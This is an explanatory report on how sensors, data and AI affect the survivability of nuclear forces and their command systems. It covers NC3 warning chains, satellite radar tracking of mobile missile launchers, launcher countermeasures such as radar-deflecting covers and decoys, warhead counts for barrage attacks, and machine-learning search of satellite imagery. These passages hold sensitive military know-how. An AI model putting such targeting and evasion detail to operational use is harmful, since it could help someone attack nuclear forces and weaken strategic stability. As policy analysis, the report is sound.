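# How AI, sensors and data expose nuclear arsenals and their command systems

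## How nuclear forces are hidden, warned and commanded

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons, which nine states have. The threat is credible only if some weapons would survive an enemy's first strike and someone with the authority to use them could learn of the attack, decide how to respond and get an order through. Deterrence therefore depends on hiding weapons from the enemy and preventing it from breaking or deceiving the command system. Cheap sensors, large flows of data and artificial intelligence (AI) that analyzes the data may make both harder.

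### How an arsenal survives an attack

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack aims to destroy that ability by striking the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system. States combine several defenses against counterforce. They harden their weapons, for example by putting missiles in reinforced silos that only a very close hit will destroy. They conceal them, above all in ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and patrol underwater. They keep them moving on aircraft or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles. They also build more weapons than an enemy can expect to destroy.

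A calculation with invented figures shows how having more launchers makes it harder to destroy them all. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying any given launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of 20 launchers is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 100 launchers it falls to about 0.6%, and on average five survive. But the 95% is the chance of finding a launcher multiplied by the chance of destroying it once found. If better sensors help raise that combined figure to 99%, the attacker's chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises to about 37%. Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a failure of the command system would leave every launcher without an order to fire, however many there were.

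The political scientist Keir Lieber thinks the balance has already moved towards the attacker. He argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. Leitenberg (2026), writing on US counterforce weapons, is wary of treating counterforce capability as something a state simply has or lacks. It depends on how well the target has hardened or dispersed its forces, on the attacker's accuracy and tactics, and on whether the attacker's own weapons have already been hit. This is compatible with the trend Lieber describes, since Leitenberg's point is that better sensors alone do not determine how a particular exchange would end.

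Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack make retaliation possible, and they also support strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. If both arsenals would survive an attack, striking first would only bring retaliation, and a leader who receives an alarming report has time to wait. If one side doubts that its weapons would survive, its leaders have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before they lose them. The other side can work this out too, which gives it a reason to fire even earlier. This can happen even if neither side wants a war and the weapons are not actually vulnerable, as long as their owner believes they are.

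### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, links, centres and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, put the American system at more than 250 components, from satellites and radars to telephone lines and the receivers aboard bombers. Successive governments added these over decades, and nobody designed them as a whole. The US Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, named five functions that they must perform together:

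- detection, warning and attack characterization, which means establishing what is coming, from where and towards what;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or fitting strike plans to the crisis at hand;
- decision-making conferencing, which connects the president with commanders and advisers;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that all of this has to work during and after an attack on the United States.

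Planners hold the system to two requirements, known as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons, and no weapon may ever be used without such an order, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict because each lock, code and second signature that blocks an unauthorised launch also adds a point at which a genuine order could fail, and a shortcut that speeds up a genuine order may also help a false one get through.

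### One warning, from satellite to silo

Hays follows a hypothetical large attack through the American system and shows where things can go wrong. Within minutes of a missile's launch from a silo on another continent, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of its engine. Later in the flight, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track the object itself. The system requires both kinds of evidence, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology. A fault or misleading light that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

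The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one assessment. Software has to work out whether the heat signal and the radar track belong to the same object, where that object will land, and how many others are flying with it. It also has to separate missiles from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms that an intruder may have planted, before officers judge the result.

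If the warning holds up, a series of scripted conferences begins, with an early one to assess the sensor data. As the evidence strengthens, a missile attack conference links the president and the secretary of defense with the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine. The president alone can order nuclear use. A military aide carries the strike options in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes printed on a card.

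Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The president may instead wait and fire after the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and respond with whatever is left. American governments deliberately leave open which they would choose. The choice matters because a state that plans to ride out an attack can survive a false alarm far more easily than one that plans to fire before impact.

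If the president orders a strike, the command centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. Satellites and ordinary radio carry it to bombers and missile crews. E-6B aircraft trail long wire antennas to broadcast it to submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so the submarines can receive it without surfacing and revealing their position. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with the right code. Commanders can recall a bomber in flight but not a missile.

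Hays built this sequence from unclassified documents, some of them old. His evidence for the conferences comes largely from records of a 1979 false alarm, so the current procedure may differ in its details.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as being as sprawling as the American one, and China's as simpler and able to adopt new technology faster because it has little Cold War equipment to refit. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under councils led by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs near their political centres. A compact system has fewer parts to attack, but losing any one of them may disable the rest.

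### How a crisis escalates, and what exposure means

Escalation across the nuclear threshold can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line, for example by using a nuclear weapon to stop a war it is losing. It is inadvertent when a state takes an action that it does not expect to cross the other side's threshold. An air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft without realising that the enemy also uses the radar for nuclear warning. Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in authority chose, such as a technical fault or an unauthorised launch. A launch in response to a false warning is harder to classify because a leader orders it, but it belongs with the accidents because the attack that prompted it never happened.

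The distinction matters in practice because a threat of retaliation may stop a deliberate attack but cannot prevent a malfunction caused by a faulty chip. The threat can also make inadvertent escalation worse by alarming the other side.

New technology enlarges the attack surface of all these routes, meaning the points at which an adversary can observe, enter, disrupt or deceive a system. These include satellite dishes, software updates and the data used to train image classifiers. The resulting exposure takes three forms. Detection means that an adversary finds the forces, as when a radar satellite catches a mobile launcher leaving its shelter. Disruption means that an adversary stops or corrupts a system, for instance by jamming the link between a command post and a bomber. Misreading means that someone interprets a signal wrongly, as when an officer takes falling space debris for a warhead.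 One form can turn into another. Cortino and Murphy worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks that merely harass part of the command system, but that its owner could mistake for the start of a real attack and perhaps blame on the wrong country.

Even a purely defensive purchase can enlarge the attack surface. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south. A large constellation of small satellites could help close the gap and would be harder to shoot down than a handful of big ones. But it also needs ground stations, data links, software and probably commercial suppliers, and an adversary can jam, enter or deceive any of them. Hays adds that the older infrared satellites were strictly certified for nuclear use, whereas many of the newer networks that may feed the same system were not. Officers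 might therefore be unsure how far to rely on data from those networks, even when it is right.

A satellite network that can track small, fast objects to protect its owner may look threatening to an adversary, because it may also help the owner hunt mobile launchers. Many American communication links and sensors serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement, so an enemy may have ordinary military reasons to attack them.

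### What AI does in the system

AI here includes both fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand and deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns from examples. NC3 has long used the rule-based kind. By the 1970s, American warning satellites used automated recognition of heat signatures to separate missile plumes from the background. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning still relies on rule-based software and that human operators validate its output. Nuclear planners have preferred systems that give the same output for the same input and whose reasoning they can check. Deep learning handles messy images and sounds far better, but it is much harder to inspect.

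AI's most basic use is classification. The software labels an image or a signal, usually with a score, to distinguish a launcher from a lorry or a submarine from a whale. AI can also fuse data from many sources. Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously held in separate systems. A model might also support decisions by summarising reports, estimating how an opponent would respond to a move, or pointing out an option that the staff had missed. AI also finds flaws in software, which helps defenders to repair them and intruders to exploit them.

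Heat sensors and radars work well together because they fail for different reasons. If a single model processes data from both, one flaw in that model could make both appear to show an attack that is not happening, which would look to officers like independent confirmation.

It is hard to tell how much of this is already in service. NORAD has described Pathfinder publicly, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile tracks in cluttered data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls existing early-warning technology semi-automated. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command in 2025, told Congress that it "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, which is a statement of intent. Some published claims go further than their evidence. Mishra and Reiner write that computer vision provides real-time monitoring of mobile launchers and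 nuclear submarines, but they cite only a guide to open-source tools.

Saltini and colleagues judged in July 2025 that cutting-edge AI was very probably being integrated. They cited projects that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic run with American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This evidence is weak, because those projects involve research and testing models on nuclear topics, not using a model in the warning chain. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 is moving ahead. Their account is probably the better guide, since it is more recent and more specific.

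Secrecy limits both accounts, because the US government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems and its official information on alert levels, and publishes no details of modern permissive action links. Outsiders can say with some confidence which jobs AI could do in the chain from sensor to order, but mostly not which models do those jobs today or what an officer sees before acting on a model's output.

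## Tracking mobile missile launchers from space

A mobile missile launcher is a very large lorry. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from photographs that the vehicle for China's DF-31 intercontinental missile is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes when loaded. An attacker who knows where a launcher is can destroy it fairly easily, so its owner relies on concealment. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020), nearly every nuclear-armed state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s, because precise weapons now threaten anything that stays in one place.

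Iraq hid its mobile missiles well in the 1991 Gulf War. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that an American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding them. Analysts disagree about whether satellites have since made such missiles easier to find, and much of the disagreement is about how far a launcher can drive between two satellite passes.

### How far a launcher can get

An attacker has to detect an object that might be a launcher, identify it as one, track it while it drives and parks, and hit it before it moves out of range. Intelligence agencies do much of the work in peacetime, mapping garrisons, shelters and patrol routes so they know which roads to watch.

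The attacker has to manage this for the whole force at once. In the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unnamed researcher reasons that some launchers will be under cover when a leader decides whether to attack, so the attacker must already have followed each of them to its hiding place. That means tracking them for days or weeks beforehand, in all weathers. The researcher treats the attacker's knowledge of a launcher's location as a probability distribution over a map. A sighting shrinks the distribution to a point, and a look at an empty road rules that road out, but the distribution spreads again between looks.

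The area that satellites must search for a mobile launcher grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. At 60 km/h, a launcher in open country could be anywhere within a radius of 10 km after 10 minutes, an area of about 314 km². After 30 minutes the radius is 30 km and the area about 2,800 km². Halving a satellite constellation's revisit time, the interval between its observations of the same place, therefore cuts the search area to a quarter.

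A 56-tonne vehicle cannot go far without a road, which reduces the area to search. Li put China's average density at 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre. At that density, the 10-minute circle contains about 53 km of road and the 30-minute circle about 480 km. Because roads bend, a real launcher would not reach the edge of the circle.

The launcher keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Li, who worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how many warheads the United States would need to destroy China's launchers if it knew where they all were when it attacked. A missile from a submarine would take about 14 minutes to arrive, and one 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher anywhere along about 5.75 km of road. The United States would need two warheads for a launcher moving at 20 km/h, eight at 40 km/h and 40 at 90 km/h, a speed such a vehicle could hardly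 sustain. A very dense road network would double those numbers. Li assumed a force of 20 launchers, so the worst case required 1,600 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 of a single type on its submarines. Li concluded that movement alone could not protect so small a force once the attacker had located it.

Outdated information about a launcher's location raises the number of warheads an attacker needs far more than the launcher's movement does. By the same calculation, the attacker needs about 18 warheads for a launcher travelling at 60 km/h. If the last sighting was 10 minutes old when the missile left the submarine, the number rises to more than 50.

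### Cameras and two kinds of radar

Optical satellites have become much cheaper. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with the SkySats that the American company Planet now operates. A SPOT weighed 1,800 kg, cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kg, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Two SPOTs could photograph a given target once a day, whereas 21 SkySats can do so six times a day on average, and Planet plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. Launch costs have fallen from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

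Even 30 evenly spaced satellite passes a day would leave 48-minute gaps. Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which over land they get about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran took hourly weather data for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and counted the hours when the sun was up and cloud covered less than a quarter of the sky. All four bases met both conditions at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7%. Three of the four did so less than 10% of the time. They conclude that even continuous optical imagery should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces. This is convincing for a large country, but the four bases are spread from the Pacific coast to Georgia. A small country under a single weather system would be clear all over much more often.

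Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, combines the echoes a satellite collects as it moves along its orbit, which gives the sharpness of a much larger antenna. Operators must choose between scanning a wide strip coarsely and steering the beam onto a small patch for a detailed image. SAR works best on parked vehicles. For a long time it could not image moving ones at all, but newer processing can detect them.

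Ground moving target indication (GMTI) is a radar mode that detects moving vehicles by their Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed, nearly 7 km per second, shifts the echoes from everything on the ground, and a lorry's motion adds only a tiny amount. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has nevertheless detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

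GMTI detects only motion towards or away from the radar, so it loses a vehicle that stops or drives across the line of sight. To follow a launcher, operators must switch to SAR whenever it parks and back to GMTI when it leaves, confirming each time that it is the same vehicle. This may be easy on an empty mountain road but impossible near a city.

### The case that launchers are becoming vulnerable

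To test the idea that sensors are making concealment less effective, Lieber and Press (2017) analyzed a hypothetical American-led operation against a small force of North Korean launchers. They built a digital map of the country's roads, worked out which stretches the mountains would hide from a satellite at each position, and counted how often satellites would pass within useful range. On average, a passing satellite could view 90% of the roads. One typical radar satellite would make about 2.5 useful passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, the time between passes could fall to 24 minutes.

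Drones would fill some of the gaps. Four Global Hawks, large surveillance drones, could watch 54% of the roads from 80 km outside the border. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a suspect vehicle, could identify targets along 84% of them. Together, the two groups could cover 97%.

Even 97% coverage of the roads would often miss at least one launcher. If each of 20 launchers had an independent 97% chance of being on a visible road, and the attacker found every launcher on those roads, which is a generous assumption, it would find all 20 only 54% of the time. With the satellites' 90%, it would find all 20 only 12% of the time. North Korea would also deliberately choose the hidden stretches. Lieber and Press answer that this would squeeze the launchers into ever smaller zones, which drones and ground sensors could then search more closely.

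Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, reach a similar view from history. In the 1950s the US government was finding Soviet air bases, partly by flying over Soviet territory and partly through Project Wringer, which questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. Most analysts at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, believed this was impossible in such a large and closed country. Long and Green argue that outsiders later made the same mistake about mobile missiles, because they did not know how much the United States had invested in intercepting signals and in other means of tracking them. This is a fair reason to be wary of unclassified estimates, including sceptical ones. But Long and Green make a claim only about intelligence, and take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular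 time.

### The case that tracking fails

Li examined Space Radar, a planned American system of 21 satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 km. Each satellite could watch a given place for up to 13 minutes before another took over. In theory the coverage was nearly continuous, so Li studied how ordinary roadsides would affect it.

The radar could not detect moving vehicles when the satellite was more than 70 degrees above the horizon, because the echo from the ground swamped the receiver. At low angles, a row of three-storey buildings three metres from the launcher would block the view until the satellite had climbed to 51 degrees. The radar could therefore detect the launcher only between 51 and 70 degrees, which is about 24% of the range from 9.5 degrees, the lowest angle at which it works, to directly overhead. Because a satellite crosses the higher angles faster, Li put the chance of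 detection at somewhat less than one in four. A hillside with a 45-degree slope had a similar effect. Trees on both sides of the road hid the launcher almost completely.

Turns also helped launchers evade tracking. Whenever a launcher drove across the radar's line of sight, it would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it could travel 200 to 560 metres at 20 km/h. At a busy junction, the radar's operators could then lose it among other vehicles.

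Li's cheapest idea was to cover the launcher with a flat-sided metal cabinet, which would reflect most of the radar's energy away from the satellite. If this reduced the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strong an echo it returns, from 10 m² to 2 m², the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. It would need 200 at 0.2 m² and 2,139 at the theoretical limit of 0.01 m².

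In the same year, the US Congressional Budget Office priced several designs for a military space radar. Fetter and Sankaran report that the most capable, which also had 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build and another $33–49 billion to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time. In GMTI mode, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time on the most optimistic assumptions, after an average delay of 2.5 to 6.5 minutes. Raising the imaging figure to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each extra one. Congress had already cancelled an early version of the programme because of worries about this kind of expense.

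*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most direct attempt to determine how many satellites would be enough to track mobile launchers. MacDonald designed a set of constellations and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variations, to see how often each would detect launchers. A second model calculated how the attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's location grew between detections, and a third covered the uncertain area with warheads. MacDonald then simulated attacks on an adversary comparable to the United States and on a weaker one. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Even those systems were vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that states already had.

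### Where the two sides differ

The dispute is partly about geography. Lieber and Press modelled a country of about 120,000 km², while Li studied one of roughly ten million km² with 1.68 million km of standard road. Both analyses could be right about the country they studied, and Lieber and Press acknowledge that rich states can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost.

They also disagree about what crews would do. Lieber and Press think a 24-minute gap between satellite passes leaves little margin for a driver racing to the next shelter. The Stanton researcher thinks it is ample, because satellite orbits are predictable and a crew can stay hidden during each pass, then move tens of kilometres in the gap. After a few such moves the attacker has lost the launcher and cannot find it again as long as it can hide. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) similarly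 criticises the literature in general for assuming that crews will operate their launchers badly. The Stanton proposal's argument is too close to MacDonald's to count as independent confirmation, and the proposal's findings are explicitly tentative.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument here, provided that satellite coverage has gaps and the crews know when they occur. To use those gaps, a country needs enough shelters within reach of one another, good data on other countries' satellites, and drivers who keep to a timetable during a war. It also needs air defences that can keep drones away, because a drone overhead leaves no gap in coverage. China and Russia are far better placed to meet these conditions than North Korea.

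### Do small radars change the answer?

The high cost figures are all for large satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE has built SAR satellites that weigh 85 kg, cost $5–10 million each and have a resolution of up to 25 cm. Fetter and Sankaran counted 18 of them in orbit. Fifty would cost at most $500 million, so MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion seems far too high.

But a small radar searches much less ground, because the area a GMTI radar can survey in a given time is proportional to its transmitter power multiplied by its antenna area. Fetter and Sankaran put this product at 4.1 kilowatt-square metres for an ICEYE satellite and 400 for the budget office's design. It therefore takes about 100 small satellites, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total, to search as much ground as one large one. The budget office's marginal price was about $1 billion per satellite, in older dollars,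 which were worth more. The small radars are thus only somewhat cheaper per square kilometre searched.

The main advantage of small radar satellites is that many can be deployed. Li's tactics of hiding behind buildings and turning across the radar beam work against a radar that looks from one direction at a time. If several satellites are above the horizon, a wall that blocks one may leave another with a clear view, and a launcher driving across one beam may be driving straight towards a different satellite. Li accepted that the United States could respond by using many satellites, but thought it would cost too much. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

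Fewer satellites could still watch the places where launchers are likely to appear. Detecting launchers as they leave a known garrison is much easier than searching a continent for them a week later. Lieber and Press calculate that a strip 150 km wide, centred on a garrison, covers every road within two hours' drive.

### The constellations of 2026

For decades the American military tracked ground vehicles mainly from aircraft, which cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime. Its E-8 JSTARS radar planes did this work until 2023 (GovExec, 2025). The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds American spy satellites, are now moving the mission into orbit. The targets are to include mobile missile launchers, tanks and lorries, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*. The command responsible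 for the Indo-Pacific, which includes China and North Korea, is to benefit first, according to Defense Daily's *GMTI Satellites to Launch in Next Year, Preceding AMTI for Space Force*.

Published dates for space-based GMTI differ. In August 2025 Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt of the Space Force said that GMTI satellites would go up within a year. The service then told Breaking Defense (2025) that these satellites could "enable" the mission but were not built for it. Defense News' *Space Force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission* (2025) gave 2028 for the first dedicated satellites, while a general quoted in Everstine's *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027* expected a capability in 2027. The NRO has since said that its low-orbit constellation, which had grown to hundreds of satellites by May 2026, supports the GMTI mission (Machi, 2026, *NRO Confirms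 Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*).

The government has not disclosed how many of those hundreds of satellites carry radar or how powerful the radars are, so their number cannot be compared with MacDonald's threshold of 50 to judge whether the United States can now track launchers. Burt also declined to say how many GMTI satellites the government plans. The Space Force was seeking about $1.2 billion for the constellation through 2028, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US Space Force to Operate New Ground Moving Target Indicator Constellation*. That is less than 1% of MacDonald's estimate, although the reconnaissance agency's classified budget probably pays for much of the system.

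Still, a constellation of this size weakens part of the sceptics' argument. When MacDonald said in 2023 that simple operating measures could keep mobile missiles safe, crews could still plan around a modest number of radar satellites. With hundreds of satellites overhead, even if only some carry radar, the gaps in coverage may become too short or irregular to use. Crews would then have to rely on technological countermeasures, some already deployed, which MacDonald argued could keep mobile missiles survivable into the near future.

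China is also building satellites quickly. Fetter and Sankaran cite more than 400 Chinese satellite launches in the two years to 2024, as part of a coordinated effort in military surveillance and targeting. They do not say how many of these satellites carry radar or can track moving vehicles. Bracken thought China mainly wanted to find ships and aircraft. The United States has no mobile land-based nuclear missiles for China to track, so Chinese moving-target satellites would matter more to the nuclear forces of India and Russia. But they would still expose American bombers dispersing to other airfields and submarines leaving port.

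Satellites produce far more data than people can examine. Bracken expects the breakthrough to come from combining satellite data with drone video, phone tracking and information from hacked computers, and sees AI as the way to direct the sensors, pick out targets and pass them to weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist quoted in Inside Science, asks whether anyone can combine so much information very reliably and deliver it in time to act. Classifier errors and AI-made decoys will make that harder.

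### What hiding costs

No overhead sensor can track a launcher inside a tunnel, so an attacker who sees one enter must watch all the exits, possibly for weeks. But tunnels are expensive and take years to build, and their entrances do not move. Lieber and Press point out that hardened sites in general are difficult to hide during construction, and that once an adversary has found one, its location remains known.

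Decoys cost much less. A stationary dummy of the right size and material may pass for a launcher in a SAR image. To deceive GMTI as well, it has to move, so it needs an engine and a driver. Jammers transmit noise on the radar's frequency and can blank out an area, but the attacker can infer from the jamming that the area may be worth searching by other means.

Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to build an intercontinental missile and its launcher into a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of such lorries used Soviet roads, and analysts could not have told them apart from the launchers even in the best satellite images. Disguising a launcher this way requires a smaller missile. Li suspected that China had already given up some range and explosive power in the DF-31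 so that it could use standard roads.

Driving nuclear weapons through civilian traffic also creates risks of accident and theft. Li proposed moving the missiles without their warheads and sending the warheads later in small, secure vehicles, which makes the force safer but slower. In one Chinese exercise Li describes, crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day of the patrol and simulated a launch on the eighth. Radio silence gives eavesdroppers less to find, but Lieber and Press warn that it also helps an enemy cut a launcher off from its commanders or imitate their orders.

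They expect the hunters to win for this reason, and because a hider has to defeat cameras, radars, drones and ground sensors all at once. The Stanton researcher replies that only radar can watch wide areas at night and through cloud, so a hider who defeats radar restores the gap, whatever else is in orbit. That is probably right for a large country with good air defences, but it is much less reassuring for one whose enemy can fly drones over its roads or plant sensors beside them.

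An attacker cannot be sure in advance which countermeasures will work. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not practise all their countermeasures in peacetime, so nobody can properly test a tracking algorithm against them, and there would be no time to learn as a nuclear war approached. This uncertainty ought to discourage a first strike. But the owner of the launchers also has to worry that they can be tracked, because an adversary that has learned to find them will not announce it.

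A country worried about losing its mobile missiles will want to disperse them early in a crisis. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and doing so could provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to survive. Satellites make it harder to choose when to disperse. A constellation too sparse to follow launchers across a country may still detect crews preparing to leave their garrisons, and the attacker would then know it had little time left to strike the launchers there. Li advised moving a few unarmed launchers occasionally in peacetime, so that movement would not look like preparation for war. Li also feared that American claims of persistent tracking, even exaggerated ones, might persuade China to keep warheads on its missiles when they moved.

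## Searching satellite images by machine

To track a launcher, someone first has to find it in the images. Besides its SkySats, Planet runs more than 150 Dove satellites, which according to Fetter and Sankaran image the entire Earth every day at 4-metre resolution. The land surface alone fills about nine trillion pixels a day.

People search satellite images slowly. In a study by Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, three University of Missouri students searched about 94,000 km² of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites. They had hundreds of hours of practice with satellite images, but still needed 60 hours each on average. At that pace, one person would need about 6,000 hours, or three working years, to search all of China once. SpaceNews reports that officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence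 Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, have therefore asked companies for machine-learning tools to do the repetitive searching, so that skilled analysts can work on problems a computer cannot handle.

### From an image to a ranked list

An image classifier scores how likely a small picture is to contain a particular kind of object. During training on labelled examples, software adjusts the classifier's internal settings until pictures of the object score high and others score low.

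For their main experiment, Marcum and colleagues trained such a network to find the missile sites. They had only 94 pictures of Chinese sites outside the area they meant to search. They shifted, flipped and rotated each picture and added black-and-white copies to produce almost 900,000 training examples. They did the same with pictures of the ground 5 km north, south, east and west of each site to produce about 3.6 million examples without a missile site. The network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

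The researchers then cut their images of the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres across, and the network scored every square. About 9,300 squares scored at least 99%. A real site usually produces high scores in several neighbouring squares, so a second program grouped nearby detections, threw out isolated ones and ranked the groups by strength. That left about 2,100 candidates covering 136 km², about 1/660 of the roughly 90,000 km² the network had scanned. A reviewer went down the list, looked at each candidate and its surroundings, and accepted or rejected it with a single keystroke.

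Four people who had never analysed satellite images finished this review in 42 minutes on average. The more practised students had needed about 57 hours, 81 times as long, to search the same area by eye. Both groups scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both missed sites and false reports. The novices found between 11 and 15 of the area's 16 sites, and two reviewers with much more experience found 15 each.

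The 81-fold gain is a saving in human labour. SpaceNews reported that the computer did the search in 42 minutes, but that excludes the about 13 hours the network had already spent scanning the images on four graphics processors. Including that time, the assisted search was only about four times faster than one person working without a break. But more processors would shorten the scan, and they are easier to get than trained analysts.

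The network gave the sixteenth site a score of 99.999%, but in only one square of the image, so the grouping program discarded it as a stray before any reviewer saw it. Reviewers can reject false alarms, but they have no way of noticing a site that has already been discarded. Such an omission is a much more serious problem for an attacker who needs to destroy every nuclear launcher than for someone mapping air defences.

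### Why a missile site is easier to find than a launcher

A typical Chinese air-defence site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a circular road joining them and earth banks around each pad. Few other things look like this from above. The sites also stay where they are, so it doesn't matter if the images are months old or the search takes 13 hours. The students searching by eye had found two sites that were missing from the researchers' original list. The network detected both, although one had a semicircular layout unlike any of the 100 or so other known Chinese sites.

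The launcher for China's DF-31 missile is 18 metres long, so it would span 18 pixels in the images that the Missouri team used and four or five in a Dove image. From above it looks much like any other long lorry, and it may be under a roof. Marcum and colleagues did not assume that a site was inactive when its vehicles were missing, because crews routinely move air-defence launchers between sites or store them in nearby buildings. The experiment therefore showed that a network can find places where launchers might be. That would help an attacker, because garrisons and shelters for nuclear missiles are also fixed, but a careful owner already assumes that the enemy knows about them.

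The same group later used a newer network to reduce the 2,100 candidates to 354, with all 16 real sites among them (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*). They then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles, and ran them on the 354 candidates. Because a real site should contain several of these close together, they combined the results, which cut the list to 55 without losing a real site. A stricter combination cut it to 26 but lost one.

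The vehicle detectors' task was easy because the researchers ran them only on places that already looked like missile sites. The team also tried more than 200 combinations and chose the best by their performance on the same 16 sites, so the method would probably do somewhat worse in a new area.

### A hundred launchers among a hundred million vehicles

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes over a large area. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a 99% accurate detector, scanning half-metre-resolution images in small overlapping squares, would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 km². They worry that reviewers who have to check so many errors will tire and stop trusting the software.

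The problem is worse for mobile launchers because they are so rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100 million other vehicles. A detector that flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other vehicles will produce 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. These figures are invented, but the false-positive rate is not pessimistic. The 2020 Missouri network flagged about 2,100 of 19.7 million squares, also about 0.01%, and its targets were more than ten times as long as a lorry.

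A second look can remove nearly all the false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the attacker counts a vehicle as a launcher only when both looks flag it, 81 of the 90 launchers (90%) and one of the 10,000 false alarms (0.01%) remain. But if a tenth of the false alarms repeat, about 1,000 remain. The attacker could instead act on any vehicle that either look flags, which catches more launchers but also many more lorries.

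| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both looks agree, errors independent | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Both looks agree, a tenth of false alarms repeat | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
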